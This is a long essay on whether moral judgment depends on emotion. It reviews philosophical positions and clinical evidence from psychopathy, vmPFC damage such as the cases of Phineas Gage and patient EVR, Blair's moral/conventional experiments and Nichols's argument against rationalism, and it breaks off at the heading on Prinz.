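# Does moral judgment need emotion? The evidence from psychopathy, vmPFC damage, autism and alexithymia

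## The claim that moral judgment needs emotion, and the tests used on it

Moral judgment is deciding that an act, a person or an institution is morally right or wrong. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century over whether it depends on emotion, and more recently psychologists have looked for an answer by studying people whose emotions are reduced or unusual. For example, two people might see a man knock a stranger down and kick him. Both call the assault wrong, but one is shaken and angry, while the other feels nothing about it, then or later. The dispute is over whether both have made a moral judgment.

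Both witnesses said the assault was wrong, and both could point out that the stranger was hurt and had done nothing to provoke it. But the second witness may only know what other people call wrong. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, compares this kind of knowledge to that of an anthropologist, who can learn how a community uses its moral words without holding its moral beliefs. A verdict based only on such knowledge is closer to a report of what other people think than to a judgment about the assault.

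A judgment can be moral as opposed to immoral, or moral as opposed to legal, prudential or aesthetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* borrows this distinction from the philosopher William Frankena. The dispute about emotion concerns the second contrast, because it is about what makes something a moral judgment at all, whether or not the judgment is correct.

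Sentimentalism is the view that moral judgments are emotions or depend on them, and philosophers associate it most with David Hume. In Book III of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), Hume asks the reader to examine a wilful murder from every side. The reader will find motives, intentions and thoughts, but no vice until he looks into himself and finds "a sentiment of disapprobation". Hume also argues that moral convictions cannot come from reason alone, because they move people to act and reason alone never does. His third argument compares a child who murders a parent with a sapling that outgrows and kills the oak it grew from. The relation is the same in both cases, yet nobody thinks the sapling wicked, so recognising wickedness must take more than recognising the relation. Hume still thinks moral judgment often needs reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism*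 (2014) quotes his later remark that much reasoning often has to come before the sentiment, so that people see clearly what they are judging.

Moral rationalism is the view that moral judgment rests on reason and could in principle be made without emotion. For Immanuel Kant, a moral law such as the ban on lying binds all rational beings, not only humans, so its basis cannot lie in human nature. In the *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), Kant tests a lying promise by asking whether everyone could adopt the rule of promising falsely when in trouble. They could not, because nobody would then believe promises, and reaching this verdict requires no appeal to feeling. Kant also describes a man who is cold by temperament and helps others purely from duty. He uses the example to explain what gives an action moral worth and assumes that the man can tell right from wrong, so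 it does not show that an unfeeling person could make moral judgments.

### Three claims about emotion

"Moral judgment needs emotion" can mean at least three things.

The constitutive claim says that having an emotion, or a disposition to it, is part of making a moral judgment. On this view the unfeeling witness is like a person with no sense of humour who correctly reports that a joke is funny, having noticed that everyone laughs. Because a disposition is enough, a judge who has heard forty assault cases this month may feel nothing at the forty-first and still condemn it sincerely. She remains someone whom assaults tend to anger. Some philosophers weaken the tie further by treating moral judgments as judgments *about* emotions. Allan Gibbard holds that an act is wrong if it would be rational for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to resent it. On his account, a witness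 could in principle judge that resentment was rational while feeling none.

According to the causal claim, emotions normally help produce moral verdicts at the time of judging. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt illustrates this with a story about a brother and sister who have sex in secret and come to no harm. Readers feel a flash of disgust, condemn the pair, and only then look for reasons. The claim depends on emotion coming before the verdict, which is open to challenge. *The role of emotion in moral psychology* (Huebner, Dwyer and Hauser, 2009) proposes that people first work out who caused what and with what intention, that they base their verdict on this analysis, and that emotion often follows the verdict. The claim also has stronger and weaker versions. Emotion Researcher's *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment* separates the idea that emotion determines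 what counts as a moral matter from the much weaker idea that it influences an opinion.

The developmental claim is that people need emotions to acquire the capacity for moral judgment, whether or not they need them afterwards. For example, a toddler pulls another child's hair, the other child screams, and the scream upsets the toddler. After enough such episodes, the toddler sees hair-pulling as wrong and not merely forbidden. Once grown, the same person might make that judgment with little or no emotion. Similarly, a child born deaf has great difficulty learning to speak, but an adult who goes deaf at fifty can still talk. So an emotional impairment caused by a brain injury at fifty is a different test from one present in infancy.

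### Single and double dissociations

Neuropsychologists call it a dissociation when one capacity is impaired and another is spared. In the textbook example, some patients who have had a stroke towards the front of the left side of the brain can produce only halting fragments of speech, yet they follow ordinary conversation fairly well. This is a single dissociation, and it suggests that understanding speech does not require speaking fluently. But the same pattern could appear if speaking were the harder task, because any moderate damage would then impair it first.

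Other patients, usually with damage farther back, talk fluently in garbled sentences and understand little of what they hear. This is the reverse of the first group's pattern, and the two patterns together are called a double dissociation. Difficulty alone cannot explain both, because speaking would have to be both harder and easier than understanding speech.

The debate over moral judgment concerns two capacities, feeling and judging. People with blunted emotions and ordinary moral judgment would show a dissociation between them. People impaired in both would be less decisive evidence that judgment needs emotion, because a third factor, such as low intelligence or a wish to impress the examiner, could spoil their judgments by itself. In both cases researchers have to measure how well someone judges, and they have mostly used two instruments to do so.

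### The moral/conventional task

The moral/conventional task tests whether people distinguish rules that are binding whatever an authority says from rules that depend on authority. The psychologist Elliot Turiel developed it in the 1970s, and Larry Nucci, Judith Smetana and others built a research tradition on it. Turiel wanted to refute the view of Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg that young children see all rules alike, as things adults impose. He needed a way to tell whether a four-year-old's "that's wrong" was a moral judgment, and he took his criteria from philosophers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that those philosophers had never agreed on them.

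The version that matters most for the clinical debate comes from the psychologist James Blair, who used it with psychopathic offenders. Dolan and Fullam (2010), in *Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders*, used the same stories and print the full set. There are eight, all set in a school. In the four moral stories a child hits another child, knocks one over, smashes the school piano, or takes someone's bag. In the four conventional ones a boy wears a skirt, two children talk in class, a child walks out of the classroom without permission, and a child turns his back on the teacher. Four questions follow each story, and the typical answers run like this:

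| Question | One child hits another | Two children talk in class |
|---|---|---|
| Permissibility: is it OK to do this? | No | No |
| Seriousness: how bad was it, from 1 to 10? | Very bad | Less bad |
| Dependence on authority: would it be OK if the teacher said anybody could do it? | Still no | Yes |
| Justification: why is it bad? | It hurts the other child | It is against the rules, or disrupts the class |

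Each "no" to the permissibility or authority question scores one point. Someone who gives the typical answers scores four out of four on permissibility for both moral and conventional stories, so those scores don't show whether the person distinguishes the two kinds. On authority, the same person scores four for the moral stories and zero for the conventional ones. Someone who thinks the teacher can permit anything scores zero on authority for both kinds of story, while someone who thinks the teacher can permit nothing scores four for both. These two people have different ideas of what a rule is, although neither separates moral rules from conventional ones.

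Other versions also ask about scope, meaning whether the act is wrong everywhere and at all times or only here and now. *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (Kelly, Stich and colleagues, 2007) lists this question among the standard ones. People are expected to judge hitting wrong in any country, but talking out of turn wrong only where there is a rule against it.

Most children can tell moral offences from conventional ones by their fourth birthday. In *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Pre-School Children*, Nucci and Turiel (1976) looked for this distinction among three- to five-year-olds at ten preschools around Santa Cruz, California. One researcher described each misdeed into a tape recorder while another questioned a child who had seen it. If the child said the act was wrong whether or not there was a rule against it, the researchers counted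 the child as seeing a moral offence. A judge who did not know the hypothesis sorted the taped descriptions separately and agreed with the children on 43 of 46 events.

Their observations also bear on where the distinction might come from. In the first four schools they recorded 98 events, 48 moral and 50 conventional. Other children, nearly always the victims, responded to 82.5 percent of the moral offences, and about two thirds of those responses were emotional, either crying or angry commands. Children responded to breaches of convention only four times, and the other responses came from adults, mostly as orders and requests. Adults reacted about equally strongly to both kinds of offence (average intensity 1.42 against 1.45), so a child could not have learned the distinction from the strength of their reactions, but could have learned it from a victim's crying. That fits the developmental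 claim, although the study recorded only what children were exposed to, not whether they learned from it. Turiel himself attributes the distinction mainly to the child's own reasoning about harm, and a child might take a victim's crying simply as information.

Philosophers took up the task because it seemed to give them a practical way, which they had lacked, to check whether someone can make moral judgments. Shaun Nichols treats passing it as a sign of a basic capacity for moral judgment. Children pass at four or earlier but do not understand guilt until about seven, so he concluded, against Gibbard, that a moral judgment cannot be a judgment about when guilt is appropriate. This argument depends on the task identifying moral judgments, and critics doubt that its pattern of answers is specific to them.

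### Sacrificial dilemmas

A sacrificial dilemma is a story about whether to harm one person to save several. The two best-known cases grew out of work by the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path, which will kill him but save the five.

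The numbers of people who would die and be saved are the same in both cases, but most people accept pulling the switch and most reject the push. Researchers call accepting the harm that saves more people a utilitarian response, after the moral theory that tells people to bring about the most good overall. They usually call refusal a deontological response, after theories built on duties and prohibitions. These labels describe only the answers, and it is much disputed whether people who give utilitarian responses reason as utilitarians would.

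The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene brought dilemmas into the debate about emotion. Drawing on brain imaging and reaction times, he proposed that the thought of killing one person as a means to save five sets off an immediate emotional reaction against it, and that utilitarian responses come from slower, conscious reasoning. In *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia*, Patil and Silani (2014) trace part of that reaction to empathy with the victim's expected distress. If they are right, people who feel less of this empathy should be more willing to kill the one to save the five.

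Dilemmas are therefore a different sort of test from Turiel's moral/conventional task, which has an expected pattern of answers. Someone who departs from that pattern may lack a distinction that four-year-olds have. The footbridge case has no agreed right answer, and "push him" is as much a moral verdict as "don't". If a group gives utilitarian answers at an unusual rate, that can show that emotion affects which verdict people reach, but not, by itself, that the group has stopped making moral judgments.

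The wording of the question also affects what a study measures. "Is it acceptable to push the man?" asks for a moral judgment, while "Would you push him?" asks people to predict their own behavior. A utilitarian too squeamish to push could answer yes to the first and no to the second. Studies have used both forms, and *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* put both to the same 102 students to measure judgment and predicted behavior separately.

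### The four populations

Two kinds of empathy come up throughout the clinical research. Affective empathy is sharing another person's emotion or responding to it with feeling. Cognitive empathy is working out what the other person thinks or feels.

Psychopathy is a personality construct marked by callousness, shallow emotion, manipulation and antisocial conduct. In offenders, researchers mostly assess it with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), a rating based on an interview and the person's files. *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal* describes psychopaths as having weaker bodily reactions to other people's distress and poorer recognition of sad and fearful expressions, but an apparently normal ability to work out what others think when the task has no emotional content.

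**Patients with vmPFC damage.** The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region behind and above the eyes, is involved in emotion and in judging the value of things. Strokes, tumours and head injuries can destroy it in adults who had developed normally. Patients with this damage often keep their intelligence and knowledge of social rules, but they show less guilt, embarrassment and compassion, and make poor decisions in their own lives.

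Autism is a developmental condition that begins in early childhood and involves differences in social communication and repetitive behaviour or narrow, intense interests. On the usual account, autistic people have more trouble with cognitive than with affective empathy, but they vary widely and researchers dispute the account.

**Alexithymia** is difficulty identifying and describing one's own emotions. *Cognitive-Emotional and Inhibitory Deficits as a Window to Moral Decision-Making Difficulties* also includes a style of thinking with little introspection in its definition. Alexithymia is common among autistic people but distinct from autism, and many people who are not autistic have it.

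These four groups have different emotional profiles, so a result from one does not carry over to the others. A psychopath may know that a victim is frightened and not care. An autistic person may not notice the fear, but be very upset on learning of it. Someone with alexithymia may feel sick and tense while watching an assault, but be unable to say whether the feeling is anger, fear or physical illness.

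No group is known to lack emotion altogether. Psychopathic offenders get angry, and patients with vmPFC damage can lose their tempers over very little. The witness who feels nothing about the assault therefore matches no established clinical group. Studies of these groups can test only how losing or confusing particular emotions affects moral judgment in people who still have others.

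## Moral insanity and frontal lobe injury: the clinical cases before 1995

Doctors had been describing people somewhat like the unfeeling witness for two centuries before psychologists gave such people moral tests. These patients talked sensibly about right and wrong but lied, stole or ruined their families with little sign of distress. Psychiatrists mostly saw people who had been like this since youth, while neurologists saw people who had changed after an injury to the front of the brain.

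### From moral insanity to the psychopath

In 1786 the physician Benjamin Rush told the American Philosophical Society that physical causes could damage a person's morals without harming the intellect. His lecture, reprinted in *Medical Inquiries and Observations, Vol. II*, distinguishes the moral faculty, which belongs to the will and acts at once without reflection, from conscience, which belongs to the understanding and judges a person's own actions more slowly. Rush thought conscience could be at full strength in someone whose moral faculty was weak or missing. He knew a well-off woman who could not stop stealing, and who would fill her pockets with bread at a friend's table if she could find nothing better. When caught, she confessed and lamented what she had done, which Rush took as proof that her judgment was sound. But lamenting is a feeling, so she is a poor example of moral knowledge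 without moral emotion.

Rush also describes Servin, a brilliant linguist, mathematician and preacher who was treacherous and cruel, and a man who showed no sign of reason but spent his life in kindness and prayer. Together, the two cases would form a double dissociation between intellect and morality. However, Rush took his account of Servin from a duke's memoirs, and he describes how both men behaved but reports no moral judgment by either.

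The French physician Philippe Pinel, working at the Bicêtre asylum in Paris, expected every mad patient to have some delusion, but he found many who had none and seemed to suffer only from fits of fury. One was a spoiled young landowner who killed any dog or horse that annoyed him, but whose judgment was perfectly sound when he was calm.

James Cowles Prichard, a Bristol doctor, retells that case in *A Treatise on Insanity and Other Disorders Affecting the Mind* (1835) and calls this kind of disorder "moral insanity". He defines it as a morbid perversion of the feelings, temper, habits and moral dispositions, without delusion or any marked defect of intellect. "Moral" had a wider meaning then, and Prichard's varieties include dejection, excitement and a form found in old age, so many of his patients would probably not count as psychopaths today. Later psychiatrists kept his observation that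 such a person can argue about anything "with great shrewdness and volubility" and still be unable to behave decently. Prichard warns that a jury would probably find a man sane if he answered its questions sensibly.

Prichard's concept of moral insanity follows less directly from Rush's ideas than it seems to. Augstein (1996), in *J C Prichard's Concept of Moral Insanity*, points out that Rush regarded a perverted moral sense as a result of madness, whereas Prichard used it to define a kind of madness. Jean-Étienne Esquirol, the Paris psychiatrist whom Prichard claimed as an ally, rejected this definition because he held that every form of madness involves some fault in the understanding. His objection also applies to later cases, because an examiner who finds no intellectual fault may have used the wrong test.

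The modern picture of the psychopath comes from the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley and his book *The Mask of Sanity* (1941). According to The New Republic's *The Man Who Invented the "Psychopath"*, about an eighth of the patients at the Georgia hospital where he worked fitted no existing diagnosis. They conversed pleasantly and passed every mental examination, but their records showed they could not lead normal lives. The book contains 15 detailed case studies, according to *Cleckley's psychopaths*.

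Cleckley describes a typical patient in a later encyclopedia article, *Psychopathic Personality*. The patient was an intelligent woman in her early twenties who stole, ran up bills that nearly ruined her father, and admitted she was in the wrong whenever her lies came out. She showed little grief when her sweetheart died in a car accident. After several stays in hospital, she wrote her psychiatrist a glowing letter about her new life, and promptly failed again. She then gave his name to employers as a reference for her "high moral standards".

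### Colour blindness and semantic aphasia

Cleckley thought that such patients knew and even professed the moral code, but that it meant nothing to them. In *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, Sackris quotes Cleckley's comparison of one patient to a colour-blind man who cannot see red. The man can learn that ripe tomatoes are red and that the top traffic light means stop. He can talk about colours for years without anyone noticing, and if he has never seen red, he may not realise what he is missing. Cleckley's patient can likewise repeat the right words about goodness, evil, love and horror, and sincerely believe that he understands them.

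The passage covers more than morality, since the patient is also blind to beauty, humour and the tragedies of serious literature. A doctor can test for colour blindness simply by showing a man two objects that differ only in colour, but Cleckley had no equivalent test for moral understanding. He inferred the deficit from the gap between what his patients said and what they did, and a person who understood morality but did not care about it would show the same gap.

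Cleckley based his theory of psychopathy on another comparison, with disorders of speech. Damage to the tongue or its nerves slurs speech, but the speaker still knows what he means. The British neurologist Henry Head had described a deeper disorder, semantic aphasia, in which patients pronounce words clearly and often produce fluent, grammatical sentences that mean little or nothing to them. Cleckley proposed that psychopathy is a semantic disorder of the whole personality. In his account, the psychopath's speech, manners and reasoning work well and produce all the signs of love or remorse, but the experiences that normally lie behind those signs are missing.

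The comparison fails in one important respect, because a listener could notice semantic aphasia from the patient's utterances, which by Cleckley's account communicate little, whereas the psychopath's moral statements are correct. In the encyclopedia article, Cleckley calls the psychopath "quite familiar with the correct ethical criteria". Whether he makes moral judgments or only mimics them therefore depends on whether judgment requires the missing emotion, which is the constitutive claim. The cases could not settle that question, and Cleckley conceded that objective evidence could not yet establish his hypothesis.

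### Scoring psychopathy

The Canadian psychologist Robert Hare turned Cleckley's description into a rating scale and published a revised version, the PCL-R, in 1991. *Hare PCL-R*, a page from the test's publisher, MHS, lists 90 to 120 minutes for the interview and an hour for reviewing the person's files. A trained rater then scores 20 items as 0 (absent), 1 (present to some degree) or 2 (clearly present), so totals run from 0 to 40.

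Eighteen of the items fall into four facets, which *Rational, emotional, or both?* lists and combines into two broader factors:

| Factor | Facet | Items | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal-affective | Interpersonal | Superficial charm, grandiosity, pathological lying, manipulation | 8 |
| Interpersonal-affective | Affective | Lack of remorse or guilt, shallow affect, lack of empathy, failure to accept responsibility | 8 |
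| Lifestyle-antisocial | Lifestyle | Proneness to boredom, impulsivity, irresponsibility, parasitic lifestyle, lack of realistic long-term goals | 10 |
| Lifestyle-antisocial | Antisocial | Poor control of behaviour, early conduct problems, juvenile delinquency, revoked conditional release, varied crimes | 10 |

The other two items, promiscuity and many short marriages, belong to neither factor and together contribute at most 4 points. The cut-off for psychopathy is partly a convention. It is usually 30, but *Psychopathic traits among a consecutive sample of Finnish pretrial fire-setting offenders* notes that Scandinavian studies have used 25. *The Risk, Need, and Responsivity Relevance of Working Alliance* describes psychopathy as a matter of degree, so offenders who score 29 and 31 need not differ in kind.

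The diagnosis partly presupposes the emotional deficit, because lack of remorse and lack of empathy are among the scored items. A researcher who selects high scorers and then reports that they lack remorse is mostly reporting a trait they were selected for. But a high score doesn't guarantee the deficit, since someone who scored zero on all four affective items could still reach 32, two points above the cut-off, by scoring the maximum on everything else. What raters score as a lack of empathy may also differ from what laboratory tests find, and researchers still dispute those findings.

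Sackris calls an inability to make moral judgments a hallmark of psychopathy, but doubts that the evidence supports this. The 20 items on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised cover missing emotions and bad conduct, and none assesses whether the person can tell right from wrong. Researchers can therefore test the moral judgments of high scorers without having assumed the result.

### Phineas Gage and patient EVR

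One of Prichard's cases, which his colleague John Addington Symonds supplied, links moral insanity to brain injury. A gentleman who was already reckless with money became more so after a severe concussion. He tried to sell property he had no right to sell, began rebuilding his house and suddenly left his family before the work was done. Symonds found no error in his thinking and certified him as morally insane.

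In 1848 an explosion in Vermont drove an iron bar up through the left cheek of Phineas Gage, a 25-year-old railway foreman, and out of the top of his head. He stayed conscious, and within months he could walk, talk and hear normally, although he had lost the sight in his left eye. *The neurobiology of moral sense* (Marazziti, Baroni and colleagues, 2013) retells the traditional version of the case, in which a serious and efficient man became insolent, foul-mouthed and unable to keep to a plan, and his old employers refused to take him back. The paper treats the case as evidence that brain damage can impair a person's ethical rules while sparing language and reasoning.

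The evidence for such a complete change is thin. Most of it comes from a few hundred words by Gage's doctor, John Harlow, who published his fullest account in 1868, eight years after Gage died. The psychologist Malcolm Macmillan, in *An Odd Kind of Fame* (2000), traced how later writers added vices that Harlow never mentioned. Gage may also have recovered a good deal, since he spent about seven years driving stagecoaches in Chile, where he had to keep to a timetable and deal with passengers. No one examined his brain when he died, and reconstructions from his skull differ on whether the bar damaged both frontal lobes or only the left. Harlow recorded that Gage swore and was obstinate, but not what Gage thought was right or wrong.

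Patient EVR, an accountant, is a much better documented case, published by the neuropsychologist Paul Eslinger and the neurologist Antonio Damasio in 1985. Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, describe him before his illness as happily married, a father of two and a leader in his community. At 35 he had an operation to remove a large tumour, which left damage to the lower and inner parts of both frontal lobes, including the vmPFC. His measured intelligence stayed well above average. But he went bankrupt after putting his savings into a business with a man others had warned him about. He also lost several jobs, and his marriage ended. He remarried within weeks and soon divorced again. Choosing a restaurant could take him hours, as he compared menus, seating plans and management.

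Neurologists called this pattern "acquired sociopathy" or "pseudopsychopathy". The resemblance to psychopathy has limits, since EVR was neither violent nor a swindler, and he was one of the main victims of his own decisions.

In a 1991 paper, Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested whether EVR had forgotten how social life works, which would explain his behaviour without appeal to emotion. They used standard tests in which he had to, for instance, think of ways to deal with an awkward social situation, foresee the consequences of an action, and work out the steps towards a social goal. He did as well as healthy people or better. They also gave him Kohlberg's moral judgment interview, whose best-known story concerns Heinz, a man who must decide whether to steal an overpriced drug for his dying wife. EVR's answers showed a level of reasoning that many healthy adults never reach.

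These results make it hard to argue that EVR had lost his moral knowledge. They are weaker evidence about his verdicts, because Kohlberg's interview is scored on the reasons a person gives. Someone who thinks Heinz should steal the drug can get the same score as someone who thinks he shouldn't. Saver and Damasio also tested EVR in a quiet room, with every problem already put into words and nothing at stake, conditions in which he might be expected to do well.

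### What the patients' bodies did

In a 1990 study, Damasio, Daniel Tranel and Hanna Damasio looked for the missing emotion by measuring skin conductance. This is how well the skin carries electricity, and it rises slightly when a person becomes aroused and sweats. They showed people neutral and emotionally charged pictures, such as mutilated bodies. Healthy people and patients with damage elsewhere in the brain responded strongly to the charged pictures. Patients with vmPFC damage on both sides, whose social conduct had also deteriorated, responded weakly or not at all when they simply looked at them.

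The same patients responded normally to a sudden loud noise, so their sweat glands and the nerves serving them still worked. When the researchers asked them to describe the pictures aloud, their sweat responses were much closer to normal. They could still be aroused, but just seeing a charged picture was no longer enough. Damasio later reported in *Descartes' Error* (1994) that one patient knew the pictures ought to disturb him and noticed that they did not.

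That remark comes close to describing knowledge without feeling. But skin conductance measures only how aroused someone is, and cannot distinguish horror from excitement. The patients were also looking at pictures, not judging whether anyone had acted wrongly.

### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio explains these findings with the somatic marker hypothesis. A somatic marker is a bodily reaction that has become attached to a kind of choice through experience. For example, a woman lends her savings to a charming acquaintance, who disappears with them. She feels sick when she finds out, and her vmPFC links that bodily state to the kind of situation that led to it.

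Years later another charming acquaintance asks her for a loan. As she imagines agreeing, her vmPFC partly reactivates the old state. Her stomach may tighten, or her brain may reproduce the pattern of such a reaction without involving the body. Either way, lending seems bad to her before she has calculated anything, and she may not know why. Reactions like this quickly rule out some options and make others attractive, leaving her only a few to reason about.

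According to the hypothesis, damage to the vmPFC breaks the link between the situation and the bodily state. The patient can still explain why the loan is risky, but he no longer feels bad when he imagines taking it. He may then compare options at great length, as EVR did with restaurants, or choose whichever offers an immediate reward.

A gambling experiment by Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues in 1994 supported this account. Players drew cards from four decks, two of which paid $100 a card but carried penalties that made them lose money overall. The other two paid $50 a card and made a profit. Healthy players gradually moved to the profitable decks, while patients with vmPFC damage kept returning to the losing ones. But the losing decks look better at first, so the patients may instead have had trouble unlearning an early preference.

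The hypothesis is about how people make decisions. Applied to morality, it would support a version of the causal claim, that bodily emotion helps determine what someone does and perhaps also what moral judgment they make. It allows that a judgment made without such a reaction can still be a moral judgment. EVR's case does not count against the developmental claim, because he had 35 years of ordinary emotional life in which to learn right from wrong.

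EVR's preserved knowledge is a problem for the constitutive claim, but its defenders could reply that he was repeating what he had learned before the operation, as Levy's anthropologist might repeat a community's moral views. Easy cases cannot settle this, because he could give the expected answers from memory alone. A new and difficult case, in which emotion normally conflicts with counting the lives saved, would be more informative. By 1994 nobody had asked EVR, or a group of patients like him, whether it was right to push the man off the footbridge.

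## Blair's experiments with psychopaths and the case against moral rationalism, 1995 to 2006

EVR lost his emotional responses at 35, after he had learned right from wrong. In the 1990s the British psychologist James Blair asked what would happen to someone who had lacked a particular response since early childhood, and tested his answer on psychopathic offenders. For about a decade, many philosophers treated his results as some of the best evidence that moral judgment depends on emotion.

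### The violence inhibition mechanism

Blair took his idea from studies of animal aggression. A dog losing a fight may roll over and bare its throat, and the attacker then usually stops. Blair proposed that humans have a counterpart, the violence inhibition mechanism, which responds to signs of distress such as a sad face or crying. Metapsychology's *The Psychopath*, a review of a later book on his work, describes the mechanism as innate, common to many mammals, and the reason they find the distress of their own kind unpleasant.

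Suppose a small boy hits his sister to get a toy. She cries, and her crying makes him want to pull back, which feels unpleasant. After this happens a few more times, just thinking about hitting brings on the unpleasant feeling, much as Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a signal that regularly preceded food. Blair adds in *Neurobiological basis of psychopathy* that the victim's distress also works as a punishment, which teaches the child to avoid the act. By adulthood the reaction may no longer depend on thinking about a victim. *Simulating murder* cites Blair's theory as an account of how a harmful action can become aversive in itself, whatever its expected outcome.

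The last step leads from aversion to judgment. The boy's bad feeling about hitting does not come from his teacher, so the teacher's permission does not remove it, and hitting still seems wrong to him. Talking in class makes nobody cry, so he never acquires the same feeling about it, and the rule is his only reason not to do it. This would explain why children separate moral from conventional offences, and it fits the reactions that Nucci and Turiel recorded in preschools.

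The theory gives negative emotion a one-sided role. Rosenberg Larsen (2022), in *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?*, objects that negative emotions often lead people to do wrong, as when a child joins in bullying for fear of becoming the next victim. This objection concerns conduct more than judgment, but it weakens the theory's explanation of why psychopaths behave badly.

Blair derived three predictions about psychopaths, who according to his theory lack a working mechanism. They would not distinguish moral from conventional offences. They would treat both kinds as conventional, so they would say hitting was fine if the teacher allowed it. And when they explained why an act was bad, they would seldom mention the victim.

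### The 1995 experiment

Blair tested 20 men at Broadmoor and Ashworth, two high-security psychiatric hospitals in England. He used the PCL-R to select ten psychopaths and a comparison group of ten other patients, similar in age and intelligence. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* notes that the psychopaths also fell under the legal category of "Psychopathic Disorder". That category was broader than the PCL-R's, so the PCL-R scores describe the men better. Because both groups came from the same hospitals, a history of crime or confinement could not by itself explain a difference between them.

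Each man heard the eight school stories and answered the four questions about each. According to a later summary by the philosopher Shaun Nichols, the comparison group distinguished the two kinds of offence on permissibility, seriousness and authority, but the psychopaths did not reliably do so on any of the three.

Blair's first prediction was therefore correct, but the second was wrong. He expected the psychopaths to score near zero on the authority question for both kinds of story, but their scores leaned towards four, the opposite extreme, for both. They tended to say that children should not talk in class or hit each other even if the teacher allowed it, treating conventional rules, like moral ones, as independent of authority.

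Blair explained this by the men's situation. Patients in secure hospitals stay until someone decides they are safe to release, and a man who wants to seem reformed has a reason to insist on every rule. On this account, the psychopaths could not tell which rules depended on authority, so they upheld them all to be safe. Someone who could tell would see that he could say it was fine for the children to talk without sounding dangerous.

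Without that explanation, the answers do not show that psychopaths think of morality as mere convention. Levy points out that they could equally well show that these men treat all norms as moral. Or the psychopaths may have known the difference and exaggerated their answers to make a good impression. The comparison patients also wanted to be released, which counts against this suggestion. But manipulation and lying are items on the PCL-R, so Blair had selected the psychopaths partly for their readiness to deceive. Later researchers redesigned the task to reduce the incentive to impress, and mostly failed to find the deficit.

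The men's justifications are harder to explain as attempts to win release. As Blair had predicted, the psychopaths referred to the victim's welfare much less often than the comparison group did, and more often said only that the act was against the rules. A patient trying to sound reformed would have had good reason to mention the child who got hurt. Still, the psychopaths may have understood reasons they didn't give, and with ten men in each group, a few unusual answers could make a large difference.

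### Responses to distress

Blair's theory also predicts that psychopaths react weakly to other people's distress. Blair and colleagues (1997), in *The Psychopathic Individual*, tested this by measuring skin conductance in 18 psychopathic men and 18 other prisoners while they looked at pictures. According to Sackris, the distress pictures showed crying faces, the threatening ones included a coiled snake, a shark's open mouth and an angry face, and the neutral ones showed objects such as books and a rolling pin.

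The psychopaths responded less than the other prisoners to the crying faces, but the two groups did not differ in their responses to the threatening or neutral pictures. The psychopaths' weakness was therefore fairly specific to distress, the kind of cue that Blair's mechanism is supposed to detect, and was not simply due to general unresponsiveness, boredom or a lower tendency to sweat.

However, the psychopaths still responded to distress, though less strongly, and skin conductance again measured only arousal. The experiment also tested grown men, while Blair's theory is about what happened to them as toddlers. Both studies compared groups, so they do not show that the men who reacted least to distress were the ones who could not tell moral rules from conventional ones.

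In *Applying a cognitive neuroscience perspective to the disorder of psychopathy* (2005), Blair reviewed the mechanism alongside other theories and proposed a broader model of several interacting emotion systems in its place. The philosophical argument that his early experiments inspired relied only on two findings, that psychopaths respond weakly to others' suffering and that they fail the task, so it did not require the mechanism to exist.

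### Nichols's argument against rationalism

Nichols developed that argument in *How Psychopaths Threaten Moral Rationalism* (2002) and the book *Sentimental Rules* (2004). He distinguished two rationalist claims. Conceptual rationalism is about what moral words mean. On this view, to call an act wrong is to say that any rational person has a reason not to do it. Empirical rationalism is the psychological claim that people's moral judgments come from their capacity to reason.

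Nichols challenged conceptual rationalism by asking students about a psychopathic criminal named John, who says he knows that hurting people is wrong but does not care. Most thought that John really did understand that it was wrong. If they were using moral words correctly, someone can, without contradiction, make a moral judgment and see no reason to act on it. Their answers are also evidence against motivational internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong has at least some motivation not to do it.

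Blair's findings entered into the argument against empirical rationalism, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Passing the moral/conventional task is a sign of core moral judgment, the basic capacity that even young children have.
2. Psychopaths fail the task.
3. Psychopaths reason about as well as other offenders who pass it.
4. Psychopaths respond unusually weakly to other people's suffering.
5. So the best explanation of their failure is a lack of feeling, not a fault in reasoning.
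6. Core moral judgment therefore depends on emotion.

The step to 5 is an inference to the best explanation, so a rationalist can resist it by finding a relevant fault in how psychopaths reason. Nichols considered whether that fault might be an inability to take another person's point of view, but rejected this partly because Blair had found in 1996 that autistic children pass the task.

Nichols did not think emotion was enough for moral judgment. He objected that Blair's mechanism could explain why people find suffering bad, but not why they judge certain acts wrong. An earthquake victim's screams are as distressing as an assault victim's, but people don't think the earthquake did something morally wrong. On Nichols's account, a person making a core moral judgment applies a rule against harming others. He thought a separate emotional response to suffering makes that rule seem more serious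 and less dependent on authority than the rule against talking in class.

Nichols's idea predicts that any rule backed by strong feeling will seem independent of authority, and he tested this with disgust. In one story, a dinner guest spits into his glass of water and then drinks it. People tended to say that this would be wrong even if the host allowed it, and those who were not easily disgusted were less likely to say so. The result supports Nichols's claim that emotion affects how people answer the authority question. But it also undermines his first premise, because it suggests that the pattern of answers supposed to mark a moral judgment is a poor sign of one. Spitting in one's own water harms nobody, and few people would call it immoral.

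Even if every premise is true, it follows only that core moral judgment depends on emotion in some way. Psychopathy begins early in life, so the men may never have learned the distinction, which would fit the developmental claim. They may instead have lacked a feeling that other people draw on whenever they judge, which would fit the causal claim.

### Prinz's stronger claim

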